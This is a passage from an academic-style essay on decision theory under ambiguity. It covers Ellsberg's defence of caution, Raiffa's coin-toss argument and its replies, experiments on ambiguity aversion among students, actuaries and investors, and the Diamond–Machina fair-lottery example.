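Ellsberg defended caution on practical grounds. When someone can't choose confidently between many probability assignments, considering the worst one leads her to options whose value depends little on which is correct, while she still gives her best estimate some weight. He imagined an advocate of Savage's axioms objecting that she counts the bad possibilities twice, since her estimate already includes them. She replies that she would rely on the estimate if they were betting pennies, but wants to know more when the stakes are high. This explains why she might choose that way but doesn't show that she should. Ellsberg admitted that the reasoning was "not uniquely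 compelling", and noted that the rule favours familiar actions over innovations, even when the familiar ones are risky.

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because he presented them one at a time. They work through the consequences in a draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). In one of their examples, adapted here to Ellsberg's colours, a maxmin agent can pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, can win 10 by betting correctly on red or black.

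She compares complete plans in advance. If she doesn't pay, betting on red is worth 3.33 and betting on black is worth 0. If she pays, her possible winnings are the same as in the second of Ellsberg's choices, so planning to bet on black is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 and planning to bet on red is worth 3.33 − 3 = 0.33. She therefore pays and plans to bet on black. At a price of 4 she would keep her money and bet on red. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, she has the same information and the same possible gain at either price, yet her bet depends on whether she has paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she should be as embarrassed as a student who lets money already spent affect a decision.

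She could abandon her plan instead. After she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the maxmin rule now favours red. But then she has paid for red-or-yellow, which she valued less than something she could have had for free. In a variant, she could have had red-or-yellow itself for free, so the fee leaves her worse off whatever ball she draws. If she foresees changing her mind, she may pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

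Eran Hanany and Klibanoff have proposed a way for her to keep to the plan. When she updates her beliefs, she discards the probability assignments that would make her deviate. In the example, if she has paid, she discards those that give black less than a 1/6 chance, and otherwise she keeps them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her view of the urn now depends on what she bought, even though she has learned the same fact about the ball either way. They conclude that a set of probabilities isn't a belief in the usual sense, because a belief should change only in response to facts.

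A defender can reply that the yellow prize was part of the plan she judged best, and that carrying out a plan is not the same as chasing a loss. A defender can also accept the embarrassment as a drawback. Gilboa and colleagues, writing in the same volume of *Economics and Philosophy*, think that coherence has to give way to justification to some extent, and some incoherence over time may result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply Gilboa's own test, whether a choice survives analysis without regret, but they predict the embarrassment without having asked anyone. Ellsberg's colleagues thought about the urns but did not consider these sequences. Neither side's evidence shows whether people would keep their choices after seeing the whole case against them.

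The critique is aimed at caution and hardly applies to imprecise beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exempt Bewley's theory from it. In *Rejoinder* (2009), they credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a real weakness in the Bayesian approach, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

They also suggest why people make Ellsberg's choices. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, as when a dealer sells a used car. Ambiguity aversion, the avoidance of bets with unknown chances, is a good habit in such cases, but they think people wrongly carry it over to urns that nobody is manipulating.

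Suspicion can justify the usual pair of choices in Ellsberg's problem only if the subject suspects that the experimenter would fill the urn differently for each choice. If she only thinks the urn contains few black balls, she should bet on red, but she should then prefer red-or-yellow as well. Once she has watched him seal one urn that will serve for both choices, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and if she still makes the usual choices, she needs Ellsberg's defence of caution to justify them.

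## Raiffa's coin-toss argument against ambiguity aversion

In 1961 Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, published an argument that used only a fair coin to try to talk people out of Ellsberg's choices. Zappia notes that Savage apparently supported the argument.

### Tossing a coin to choose the colour

Suppose a fraction q of the balls are red in the urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. If you toss a coin and bet on red for heads and black for tails, your chance of winning is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. The q cancels out, so your chance is the same as with the urn that holds 50 of each colour. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) applies this to a World Cup final, where tossing a coin to decide which team to back gives you a 50% chance of winning the bet even if you know nothing about football.

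Ellsberg (2001) reports in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his 1962 doctoral thesis, that Raiffa tried this argument on his students. At first, most offered much more to bet on a colour of their choice from the known urn than from the unknown one, for example $35 against $5. After Raiffa pointed out that they could choose the colour by tossing a coin, they eventually offered the same for both.

Ellsberg agreed with the students' final answer, and his own decision rule gives it too. Suppose $100 has utility 10 and $40 has utility 5. His best guess is that half the balls are red, he considers any share from a quarter to three-quarters reasonable, and he gives equal weight to his best guess and the worst reasonable share. A bet on red is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, and so is a bet on black. But tossing a coin to pick the color has an expected utility of 5 whatever the share is, so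 he would pay $40 for the toss and less than $40 for either bet alone.

Raiffa's argument doesn't affect Ellsberg's original question, whether people would rather bet on red from the known urn or on red from the unknown one. Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that he never let anyone choose both the colour and the urn, and someone who has to bet on red can't hedge by tossing a coin. He guessed that Raiffa's students would have gone back to offering $5 if they could bet only on red, but Raiffa never tested this. The argument shows that nobody should pay extra for the known urn if she can choose the colour, but many decisions don't allow that. For example, a patient considering an untried treatment can't bet on its failure instead.

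### The compound bet

Raiffa's other version uses the three-colour urn and doesn't require a free choice of colour. In this urn, people usually prefer a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on black-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow. Raiffa offers two pairs of bets, and in each pair a coin decides which bet you get. The known pair gives you red on heads and black-or-yellow on tails. The unknown pair gives you black on heads and red-or-yellow on tails.

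| Ball | Known pair, heads | Known pair, tails | Unknown pair, heads | Unknown pair, tails | Chance of $100 with either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | 1/2 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 1/2 |
| Yellow | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/2 |

Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers the known pair's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems she should prefer the known pair. But if the ball is yellow, the two pairs pay the same, and if it is red or black, they differ only in which side of the coin wins. Raiffa wrote that "something must give" and suggested that it should be her original preferences.

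The maxmin rule, which values a bet by its lowest expected utility, can give either answer. Let the prize have utility 1 and let every mix of black and yellow be possible. If she applies the rule to each bet and then averages, the known pair is worth ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ½ and the unknown pair is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. If she applies it to each pair as a whole, both pairs are worth ½.

To get a contradiction, Raiffa needs three premises:

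1. Monotonicity: if she prefers the bet that one pair gives on heads to the bet that the other gives on heads, and likewise on tails, she prefers that pair.
2. Order: she doesn't care whether the coin lands before or after someone draws the ball.
3. Reduction: she judges a pair by its overall chances, so if two pairs give the same chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball, she is indifferent between them.

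If the coin lands first, monotonicity implies that she prefers the known pair. If someone draws the ball first and hides it, reduction implies that she is indifferent between the pairs. Order requires her to rank them the same way in both cases, so anyone who keeps Ellsberg's choices must reject at least one of the premises.

### Ellsberg's reply

Ellsberg rejected monotonicity. He was indifferent between the two pairs but still preferred red to black when those were the only bets on offer. He explained that his decisions depend on his probabilities for payoffs, not for events. He has no definite probability for black, but he has one for winning with the unknown pair.

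Raiffa had called his premise "strict dominance", a principle that is very hard to reject. Ellsberg replied that dominance, as Raiffa himself had defined it in a textbook with Duncan Luce, compares payoffs state by state. Here there are six states, one for each combination of colour and side of the coin. The known pair pays more in two of them, the unknown pair pays more in another two, and they tie in the rest, so neither dominates. Raiffa needed the independence axiom, extended to lotteries whose prizes are bets with unknown odds. People who make Ellsberg's choices already reject the sure-thing principle, so they have no new reason to accept this premise.

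Ellsberg also found that Luce and Raiffa had once been less sure of a closely related axiom, proposed by Herman Rubin. Suppose a chance device decides whether you face a real decision or one in which your choice makes no difference. Under Rubin's axiom, you should choose as you would in the real decision. Luce and Raiffa discussed three objections to it and, when their full list of axioms turned out to be inconsistent, named it as a candidate for deletion.

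Ellsberg had changed his mind too. In 1954 he had called independence "almost impregnable" and written that people who broke it in practice would probably admit, on reflection, that they should follow it. In 1962 the economist Jacques Drèze reminded Ellsberg that he had once urged Drèze to stop attacking the sure-thing principle. By then Ellsberg had reflected on his own examples and rejected the principle, which Savage had kept after reflecting on Allais's.

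### Does the hedge survive the toss?

The statistician John Pratt asked Ellsberg a harder question in a private letter. Suppose Ellsberg commits to the unknown urn, betting on red if a coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, he holds a bet on red from the unknown urn, though he has said he prefers a bet on red from the known one. Pratt thought Ellsberg would surely pay a dollar to switch, and should therefore have chosen the known urn before the toss.

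Ellsberg answered that he wouldn't pay anything to switch. He imagined a statistician who is offered one of two sealed envelopes, one holding a ticket on red from the unknown urn and the other a ticket on black from the same urn. If the statistician doesn't know how the envelope was selected, he might pay $30 for it. If he knows that a coin toss selected it, he might pay $40. If he then opens it and finds the ticket on red, he need not pay even ten cents to exchange it for a ticket on red from the known urn.

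On this view, the value of a ticket depends on how its owner got it. Two people could have identical tickets and the same knowledge of the urn, yet one would value hers at $30 and the other at $40. Ellsberg attributed this to not knowing what process had led to the offer, rather than to suspicion of the person who made it. But the toss gives no information about the balls. Once the coin has landed heads, the chance of winning is the share of red balls, and the ticket holder knew beforehand that either result would leave her with unknown odds.

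Ellsberg's best defence is to treat the toss as a policy. He would bet at long odds that he would win close to half the time over many such tosses, but he wouldn't make a similar prediction about a series of bets on red whose origin he didn't know. Someone who took Pratt's advice and paid a dollar to switch after every toss would also win about half the time, but would have spent a dollar per bet. This is a good reason to keep the ticket if she thinks about the whole series, but it is less convincing for a single toss, where she has to stick to a plan even though the uncertainty it removed has returned. The maxmin agent who paid for the yellow prize in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example faced the same difficulty.

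Ellsberg thought that statisticians who choose their samples at random often have the same motive. A random sample lets them predict their average error whatever the population is like. Savage admitted that "Bayesian statistics has no formal reason to recommend randomization at all", because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of its components' expected utilities and can't be higher than the best of them. He explained the practice by people's imperfections and by the interest that more than one person usually has in an experiment. Ellsberg's and Savage's explanations both fit what statisticians do, so although the practice shows that Ellsberg's attitude is not eccentric, it doesn't show that the attitude is right.

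If we reject monotonicity, Raiffa has still shown that an ambiguity-averse person can't value a coin toss between bets by averaging the values she gives each bet on its own. She must also keep the bet the coin selects, or explain why she tossed the coin. But she has no reason to change her original choices.

### Coin first or ball first

Another reply is that the coin removes the uncertainty only if it is tossed after the draw. Raiffa suggested imagining that the ball has been drawn but not shown to you. Whatever its colour, the coin then gives you an even chance of winning. Saito points out that you could equally consider each side of the coin in turn, and under each you still face an urn with unknown contents. He regards both views as legitimate and thinks the second makes more sense if the coin is tossed first.

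Saito represents the difference with a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far a person believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. She values a toss between bets at

δ × (its value if the toss removes the uncertainty) + (1 − δ) × (the average value of the separate bets)

Suppose a maxmin agent thinks that between 25 and 75 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red. With a prize of utility 1, a bet on either colour is worth 0.25 and the toss is worth 0.25 + 0.25δ. If δ is 1, she pays nothing extra for the known urn when she can choose the colour. If someone else chooses the colour, she still values the known urn at 0.5 and the unknown one at 0.25.

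Caring about the order for its own sake is hard to defend. If the experimenter tosses the coin and draws the ball behind a screen, the bettor cannot know which came first, and the order makes no difference to what she can do. The order matters if she sees the coin land before the draw and can still exchange her bet, but then she has to answer Pratt's question again. Saito also asks whether she would act on the result of the toss. Someone who slightly prefers red may refuse to bet on black if the toss selects it.

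Two results that Saito cites make the same problem precise. Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey proved that a dynamically consistent agent, whose later preferences agree with her earlier plans, has no preference for randomizing. Christoph Kuzmics proved that an agent behaves as if she were neutral about ambiguity if she can toss a coin in her head, commit to the result and believe that this removes the uncertainty. So an ambiguity-averse agent who can do this will show her aversion only when someone else sets the terms of the bet.

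If we drop the assumption that the order of the coin toss and the draw doesn't matter, Raiffa's argument applies only when the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed. If the coin is tossed first, an ambiguity-averse person can prefer the pair of bets with known odds and keep Ellsberg's choices without contradiction.

### Rejecting reduction

Someone who rejects reduction can value the known pair at ½ and the unknown pair at ⅙, whatever the order of the toss and the draw, because she works out what each bet is worth before she considers the coin. She can then satisfy monotonicity and order and still make Ellsberg's choices. But in each row of the table, both pairs give her an even chance of winning. She would therefore give up as much as a third of the prize's utility to have heads win instead of tails when the ball is red, and tails instead of heads when it is black. It is hard to think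 of a reason to care which side of the coin wins for each color.

If she rejects reduction, her aversion may also seem to come from trouble with compound lotteries. Ellsberg didn't reject it. He said he would pay as much for a bet on the unknown urn as for one on the known urn if he knew that someone had picked the number of red balls at random from 0 to 100, which treats a two-stage chance as equivalent to a simple one. He disliked having no definite chances at either stage.

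Without the reduction assumption, the argument no longer shows that the two pairs are equally good, so it gives her no reason to revise her choices. But it does show that she cares how a chance of winning comes about, even when that chance is the same whichever ball is drawn.

### Do ambiguity-averse people value randomization?

If people avoid the unknown urn because its odds are unknown, and think a coin toss would fix this, they should like random mixtures of bets on it. Dominiak and Schnedler (*Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, 2009) tested this and found no positive association between avoiding unknown odds and liking such mixtures. A non-negligible number of those who avoided unknown odds even seemed to dislike randomizing, which the leading theories of ambiguity aversion don't allow. They may have failed to see that randomizing was a hedge, as Raiffa's students did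 at first, or they may have seen this and thought that a coin toss can't make up for the urn's unknown odds. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and only the second answers Raiffa's argument.

Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, asked people to make two bets on the same draw from an urn of unknown composition, with a coin toss deciding which bet would pay. They varied the order of the draw, the toss and the decision, and could not reject the hypothesis that order makes no difference. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (2019), they reported that Raiffa's premise that order doesn't matter seems to hold, and that few people hedged despite a fairly obvious opportunity. The low level of hedging weakens the support for the premise, because people who ignore the coin will choose the same way whenever it is tossed, and Raiffa's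 argument needs people who take the coin into account and still don't care about the timing.

Raiffa's coin toss also complicates experiments that measure ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay for only one, selected at random, so that each answer has a real stake. Suppose an experimenter asks whether you would rather bet on red from the known urn or the unknown one, asks the same about black, and then tosses a coin to decide which answer counts. If you choose the unknown urn both times, you have an even chance of winning whatever it contains, as in Raiffa's argument. Your answers then make you look as if you don't mind ambiguity, even if you dislike it.

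A similar problem arises with the three-colour urn. If a coin decides which of Ellsberg's two questions counts, the usual answers amount to choosing the known pair of bets, and the minority's answers amount to choosing the unknown pair. A maxmin agent who considers the questions together is indifferent between these pairs, so she could answer like someone who likes ambiguity without being worse off.

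*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether people treat the questions this way. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single problem, and the other half considered each choice separately. This is hard to reconcile with the low levels of hedging that Oechssler and colleagues found, though the difference may come from the designs. If about half of ambiguity-averse people do combine their answers, experiments that pay for one question at random will miss some of them. Those experiments will detect ambiguity aversion more reliably in people who consider each bet separately, as Raiffa's monotonicity premise requires, than in people who judge the whole package, as Ellsberg did.

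## How far ambiguity aversion survives money, expertise and familiar subjects

People avoid unknown odds most often when they have a moderate chance of a gain, as in Ellsberg's urns. Many people prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, as Ellsberg suspected they might, and some prefer them when facing a loss. The economists Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen surveyed these experiments in 2015. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann report that people do avoid ambiguity when a loss is unlikely. They warn that economists often apply theories of ambiguity aversion to rare events and losses, where the evidence may not match the theory.

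*Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) describes an unpublished experiment by Parayre and Kahneman in which 58 subjects chose between a known chance of winning $100 and an unknown chance within a range around it. When the known chance was 7.5% and the range was 0 to 15%, 74 percent preferred the unknown chance and 12 percent the known one. When the known chance was 50% and the range was 0 to 100%, 60 percent preferred the known chance and 26 percent the unknown one. When the known chance was 90% and the range was 80% to 100%, 50 percent preferred the known chance and 34 percent the unknown one. When subjects stood to lose $100 instead, most preferred the known chance at 7.5% and 50%, but at 90%, 47 percent preferred the unknown chance and 22 percent the known one.

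Some of these preferences may come from beliefs. Parayre and Kahneman also asked 72 people which chance in each pair was greater. At the low end, 47% thought a chance between 0 and 10% was greater than a 5% chance, and 28% thought the opposite. At the high end, half thought a 90% chance was greater than one between 80% and 100%, and 21% thought the opposite. People with these beliefs would make the same bets even if they didn't care about ambiguity. Judgements didn't differ significantly in the middle of the scale, so beliefs don't explain the preference there. Bets like Ellsberg's are therefore the best test of ambiguity aversion, and the weaker results elsewhere are less evidence against it than they seem.

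### Larger prizes

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) asked students for the lowest price at which they would sell a bet on the colour of a ball. They chose the colour themselves, and he paid out on every bet. With a prize of 2 Canadian dollars, 104 students priced a bet on an urn with five red and five black balls at $1.06 on average, and a bet on an urn with an unknown mix at $0.88, which is 17 percent less. With a prize of $20 and 38 other students, the average prices were $8.37 and $6.66, which is 20 percent less. The share of students who priced both bets the same was 22 percent with the $2 prize and 13 percent with the $20 prize.

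Multiplying the prize by ten didn't eliminate the aversion. Halevy also improved the recruitment and the instructions in the second experiment, so the small increase may not be due to the money. Twenty dollars is also far below the stakes Ellsberg had in mind when he defended caution, so these experiments can't show how much more cautious people become when a mistake could ruin them.

### Insurers and actuaries

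Insurers are a natural group to study because they price risks that they often can't estimate well. *Economic Rationality* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2019) reviews the earlier surveys. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), Cabantous (2007) and Cabantous et al. (2011) gave insurance professionals hypothetical cases and typically found that the professionals asked for higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous.

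A higher premium need not mean ambiguity aversion, however. Heath and Tversky tested the wording that Hogarth and Kunreuther had used. They asked people to imagine heading a department in an insurance company and estimating a 1% chance that a client would lose $100,000 over a defective product. Some read that they felt confident about the estimate, and others that they were considerably uncertain about it. In the confident group, 45% expected a later estimate to be higher, compared with 75% in the uncertain group. This is reasonable, since an estimate of 1% has much more room to rise than to fall. If uncertainty raises someone's expected probability from 1% to 1.5%, the expected loss rises from $1,000 to $1,500, and an expected-utility maximizer would charge a higher premium.

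Aydogan and colleagues avoided this problem by using decks of cards and real money. In a temporary laboratory at the 2018 International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin, they tested 84 actuaries with an average of 13 years' relevant experience, and compared them with 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan. Both groups preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. The actuaries were volunteers, and they may have brought a professional habit of charging extra for uncertain estimates to a game where there was no reason to do so. But a poor understanding of probability is unlikely to explain their preference.

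### Chances in two stages

The argument that ambiguity aversion is a failure of arithmetic comes mainly from Halevy. Besides bets on a first urn with known contents and a second with unknown contents, he offered bets on two urns whose contents depended on a draw with known chances. For the third urn, he drew a number from 0 to 10 to decide how many of the ten balls were red. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. The first, third and fourth urns each give a 50% chance of winning, so anyone who multiplies the chances correctly and cares only about the overall chance will give all three the same price.

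Only 23 of the 142 students in the two experiments gave the three urns the same price, and 22 of them also priced the unknown urn the same as the known one. Of the 119 who gave the three urns different prices, 113 also priced the known and unknown urns differently. Part of this association comes from 17 students who priced every bet at exactly half the prize, perhaps just because it was a convenient number, but the association remained after Halevy removed them.

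The result is awkward for Ellsberg, who said he would pay as much for a bet on an urn filled like Halevy's third as for one on the known urn. Only one of the 142 students priced the urns as Ellsberg would have, giving the same price to the three with known chances and a different price to the unknown one. The usual version of the maxmin theory also describes this pattern.

Most of the others fell into two groups of about equal size, which together made up around 70 percent of the students. One group cared about how widely the first draw spread the possible chances, as in the smooth model if its curve φ also applies to draws with known probabilities. The other fitted a theory that Uzi Segal published in 1987. In Segal's theory, a person works out what the second draw is worth for each result of the first, then treats those values as prizes, using a risk function each time. (Buchak uses a similar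 function but applies it only to the final outcomes, so her agent would give the three urns the same price.)

The last three columns of the table show the known chance of the prize that would be worth as much as each bet. These values hold if the person treats every mix in the unknown urn as equally likely, φ is the square root, and the risk function squares probabilities.

| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize | Expected utility | Smooth model | Segal's theory |
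|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Number of reds drawn from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| All red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The average prices hide these differences because the two groups disagree about the fourth urn. About a third of the students had rankings that matched neither theory exactly. Halevy assigned them to the closer theory, so the group sizes are approximate. He concluded that failure to combine chances is "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox".

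Later experiments disagree about how general this is. Aydogan and colleagues cite two studies that also found a tight association, by Soo Hong Chew and co-authors (2017) and by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich (2016). Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a weaker one in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015). They offered 115 French students bets with a €50 prize and paid each student for one choice. Of the 30 who were neutral about ambiguity, 17 didn't price the two-stage bets like the simple one. Some of those 17 may only have been imprecise, because a student had to give exactly the same value to four different bets to count as combining chances correctly.

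More importantly, four of the 17 students who combined the chances correctly still avoided ambiguity, and all four were among the 75 advanced engineering students in the sample. The engineers were no better than the other students at combining chances, but only 20 percent of them were neutral about ambiguity, compared with 37.5 percent of the others. Four people are not many, but the evidence from the actuaries is similar and clearer. The actuaries were better than the Bocconi students at combining chances, and their treatment of two-stage bets was not associated with their treatment of ambiguity, whereas the students' was. Aydogan and colleagues also cite a study of climate policymakers in which those who were better at updating their beliefs combined chances more successfully but had the same attitudes to ambiguity as the others.

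*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports an experiment with students and policymakers in which attitudes to two-stage uncertainty were much more strongly associated with attitudes to ambiguity when subjects had to supply the first-stage probabilities themselves than when they knew them. Most subjects combined known probabilities correctly when the probabilities were simple enough.

Complicated lotteries may therefore explain much, but not all, of the ambiguity aversion that experimenters find in students. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite later work by Halevy in which 20 to 30 percent of subjects still weren't neutral about ambiguity after he had taught them to combine the chances. Their choices are better candidates for a departure from expected utility that survives reflection than those of the typical subject, who may choose differently after doing the arithmetic.

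### Betting on what you know

Heath and Tversky found that whether people would rather bet on their own judgement or on a lottery depends on the subject. If people simply disliked unknown odds, they would prefer the lottery whatever the subject, because nobody knows exactly how reliable their own judgement is. In the experiment, 55 students answered multiple-choice questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet that an answer was right or take a lottery with the same chance of winning, such as a 75% lottery for an answer they were 75% confident in.

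Students who played for money favoured their own answer in 29 percent of choices when their confidence was 50 percent or less, and in 55 percent when it was 75 percent or more. The figures for unpaid students were 22 and 69 percent, so money weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In a repeat of the experiment, people favoured their own answer in 70 percent of choices when they felt confident, even though the lottery's chance of winning was six percentage points higher.

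Confidence isn't the whole explanation, because a person can know a subject well and still think her prediction is unlikely to come true. Heath and Tversky asked 108 students about events such as the next Oscar for best picture. When the students gave their guess less than an even chance, they chose to bet on it over a lottery with the same chance of winning 61 percent of the time if they felt knowledgeable, but only 36 percent of the time if they felt ignorant.

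The most direct test involved 12 students who knew about politics but not football and 11 who knew about football but not politics. Each ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning, one in each subject and one on a lottery. They put the bet on their strong subject first 192 times, the lottery 74 times and the bet on their weak subject 79 times. The lotteries would have won 69 percent of the time but the bets on the strong subject only 60 percent, because people were more overconfident about what they knew.

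In another experiment, which left out probabilities, Heath and Tversky asked 68 students at Stanford to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. The median price was $7.50 for a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates lived on campus, and $10 for the opposite bet. For a similar pair of bets about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, with the figure at 70%, the median prices were $3 and $7. By median price, the students valued each Stanford bet above its Las Vegas counterpart, which no single set of probabilities allows. The pattern is the same as with Ellsberg's two urns, except that no bet had known odds.

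Heath and Tversky explain these results by credit and blame. A football expert who wins a bet on a game can take the credit, and she can call a loss an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish when she is wrong. Betting on a lottery falls in between. This would also explain why, in research they cite, executives who regularly make uncertain business decisions reject the comparison with gambling.

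Moore and colleagues (2010) separated uncertainty about one's own ability from uncertainty about chance and found that competence and ambiguity each had an effect, so the competence effect doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is an illusion. When the ambiguity came from chance, their subjects preferred a lottery with known odds to an ambiguous bet on their own ability.

Source preference is a preference for one kind of uncertainty over another when the judged probabilities are the same. Mohammed Abdellaoui and co-authors developed a theory of it in 2011, in which a person's attitude can differ between events that arise in different ways, such as draws from an urn and movements of a stock. The theory fits Heath and Tversky's results, but it leaves open whether a person's attitude really changes with the source or whether she only thinks she knows more about some sources than others. *Ambiguity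 Attitudes about Investments* separates attitude from perceived knowledge in a representative sample of investors, who considered a familiar company's stock, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one of these tended to be averse to it about the others. This is some evidence of a general attitude, which a defence of ambiguity aversion needs.

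### When no clearer bet is in view

In 1995 Craig Fox and Tversky proposed that people avoid ambiguity because a comparison makes them feel ignorant, an explanation they called comparative ignorance. They found that people priced the known urn above the unknown one when they saw both, but the difference seemed to disappear when each person saw only one. Comparative ignorance may also explain an earlier finding, cited by Heath and Tversky, that people avoid the unknown urn more when they expect others to see what is in it.

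Halevy suggests a different interpretation, that people may find it harder to price a single bet than to say which of two is better. If so, prices given in isolation are partly arbitrary and may not show a real preference, and comparing the bets reveals an attitude people already have instead of creating it. The average prices fit both explanations.

Heath and Tversky found another preference that is harder to defend as a response to thin evidence. They offered 184 people a choice between betting on whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow and betting on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without letting them check. Sixty-seven percent chose tomorrow. Participants had no better evidence about tomorrow than about yesterday, and because they could bet either way, they had no reason to fear that someone had fixed the odds against them. The only relevant difference seems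 to be that other people already knew yesterday's result.

Ellsberg, and Gilboa and colleagues, base their defences of caution on how much a person knows. Under Ellsberg's rule, the maxmin rule and the smooth model, the value of a bet on the unknown urn depends on a person's information about that urn, and placing a known urn beside it doesn't change that value. So a person who values the unknown urn less only while she can see the known one isn't following any of these theories. She could say that the comparison made her notice how little she knew, but then she should keep paying less for the unknown urn even after the known urn has gone. Halevy's students priced all four urns in one sitting, so their answers can't show how many of them would do this.

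## Fair lotteries

People who make the Allais or Ellsberg choices are usually deciding about their own money, but some people also depart from expected utility when they decide for others. They would rather hold a fair lottery for a good than give it to one person outright. The dispute about this preference began with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. He concluded that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

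Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying the axioms to social choices. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If the government has no preference about who gets it, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to one person outright and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

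Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a household version of the example. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She strictly prefers tossing a coin for it to giving it outright to either child.

She might have reasons for tossing a coin that expected utility can easily accommodate. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention that lotteries guard against prejudice and corruption, and spare officials from "playing God". If the coin prevents a quarrel, the toss has better consequences. The example is a problem for the theory only if she still prefers to toss when she is sure that she has no favourite and that the children will behave equally well either way.

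### Why expected utility forbids the toss

If the outcomes are just "Abby gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. If both are worth 10, the toss is worth 10. If the first is worth 10 and the second 9, the toss is worth 9.5, and the mother should give the treat to Abby. An average can't exceed both of its terms, so an expected-utility maximizer can be indifferent among the three options but can't strictly prefer the toss to both of the others.

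Her preference also violates the sure-thing principle.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | Abby | Abby |
| Toss, heads for Abby | Abby | Ben |
| Toss, heads for Ben | Ben | Abby |
| Give it to Ben | Ben | Ben |

The top two options have the same outcome on heads, and so do the bottom two. On tails, each pair offers the same choice between Abby and Ben. The mother prefers "toss, heads for Abby" to "give it to Abby", so by the sure-thing principle she should also prefer "give it to Ben" to "toss, heads for Ben", but she prefers the toss.

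Buchak's theory permits the Allais choices, but it can't justify the mother's preference for tossing a coin. A risk function changes how much weight the better outcome gets, but the value of a lottery can't exceed that of its best outcome. If the mother slightly prefers Abby to have the treat, perhaps because Abby tidied her room, and tosses anyway, she chooses a first-order stochastically dominated option. Even Allais's short list of requirements for rationality rules that out. As long as the outcomes include only who gets the treat, her preference departs further from expected utility than the Allais choices do.

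### Why not toss again?

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells the story of a mother who tosses a coin to decide whether Abby or Ben gets a treat. Abby wins, and Ben argues that his mother should toss again, since she has just shown that she prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat. If she looks at the situation afresh, Ben is right. But the same argument would apply after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat, and she might also pay a little for each new toss.

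Ben's mother answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance". She is a resolute chooser, who carries out her plan because she counts the risk that Ben has already run. Ben relies on the rule that only what can still happen matters, as does Hammond's argument for expected utility. Epstein and Segal report that Hammond recognized that the rule leaves no room for this kind of fairness.

Suppose the mother ranks procedures by multiplying the children's chances. Giving the treat to Abby scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores ½ × ½ = ¼. Now suppose Abby wins the toss. If the mother ignores that toss, she compares 0 with ¼ and tosses again. If she judges the whole procedure, keeping to the result still scores ¼. Tossing again only when Abby wins would give Abby a ¼ chance and Ben a ¾ chance, which scores 3/16, so she gives Abby the treat.

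Machina gives the same answer to defend people who violate independence when choosing for themselves. Epstein and Segal find it much more convincing for social choices, and they seem right. Ben's claim to a chance is weaker once he has had one, but it is less obvious why a danger someone has already survived should affect which lottery she takes next.

### Harsanyi's reply

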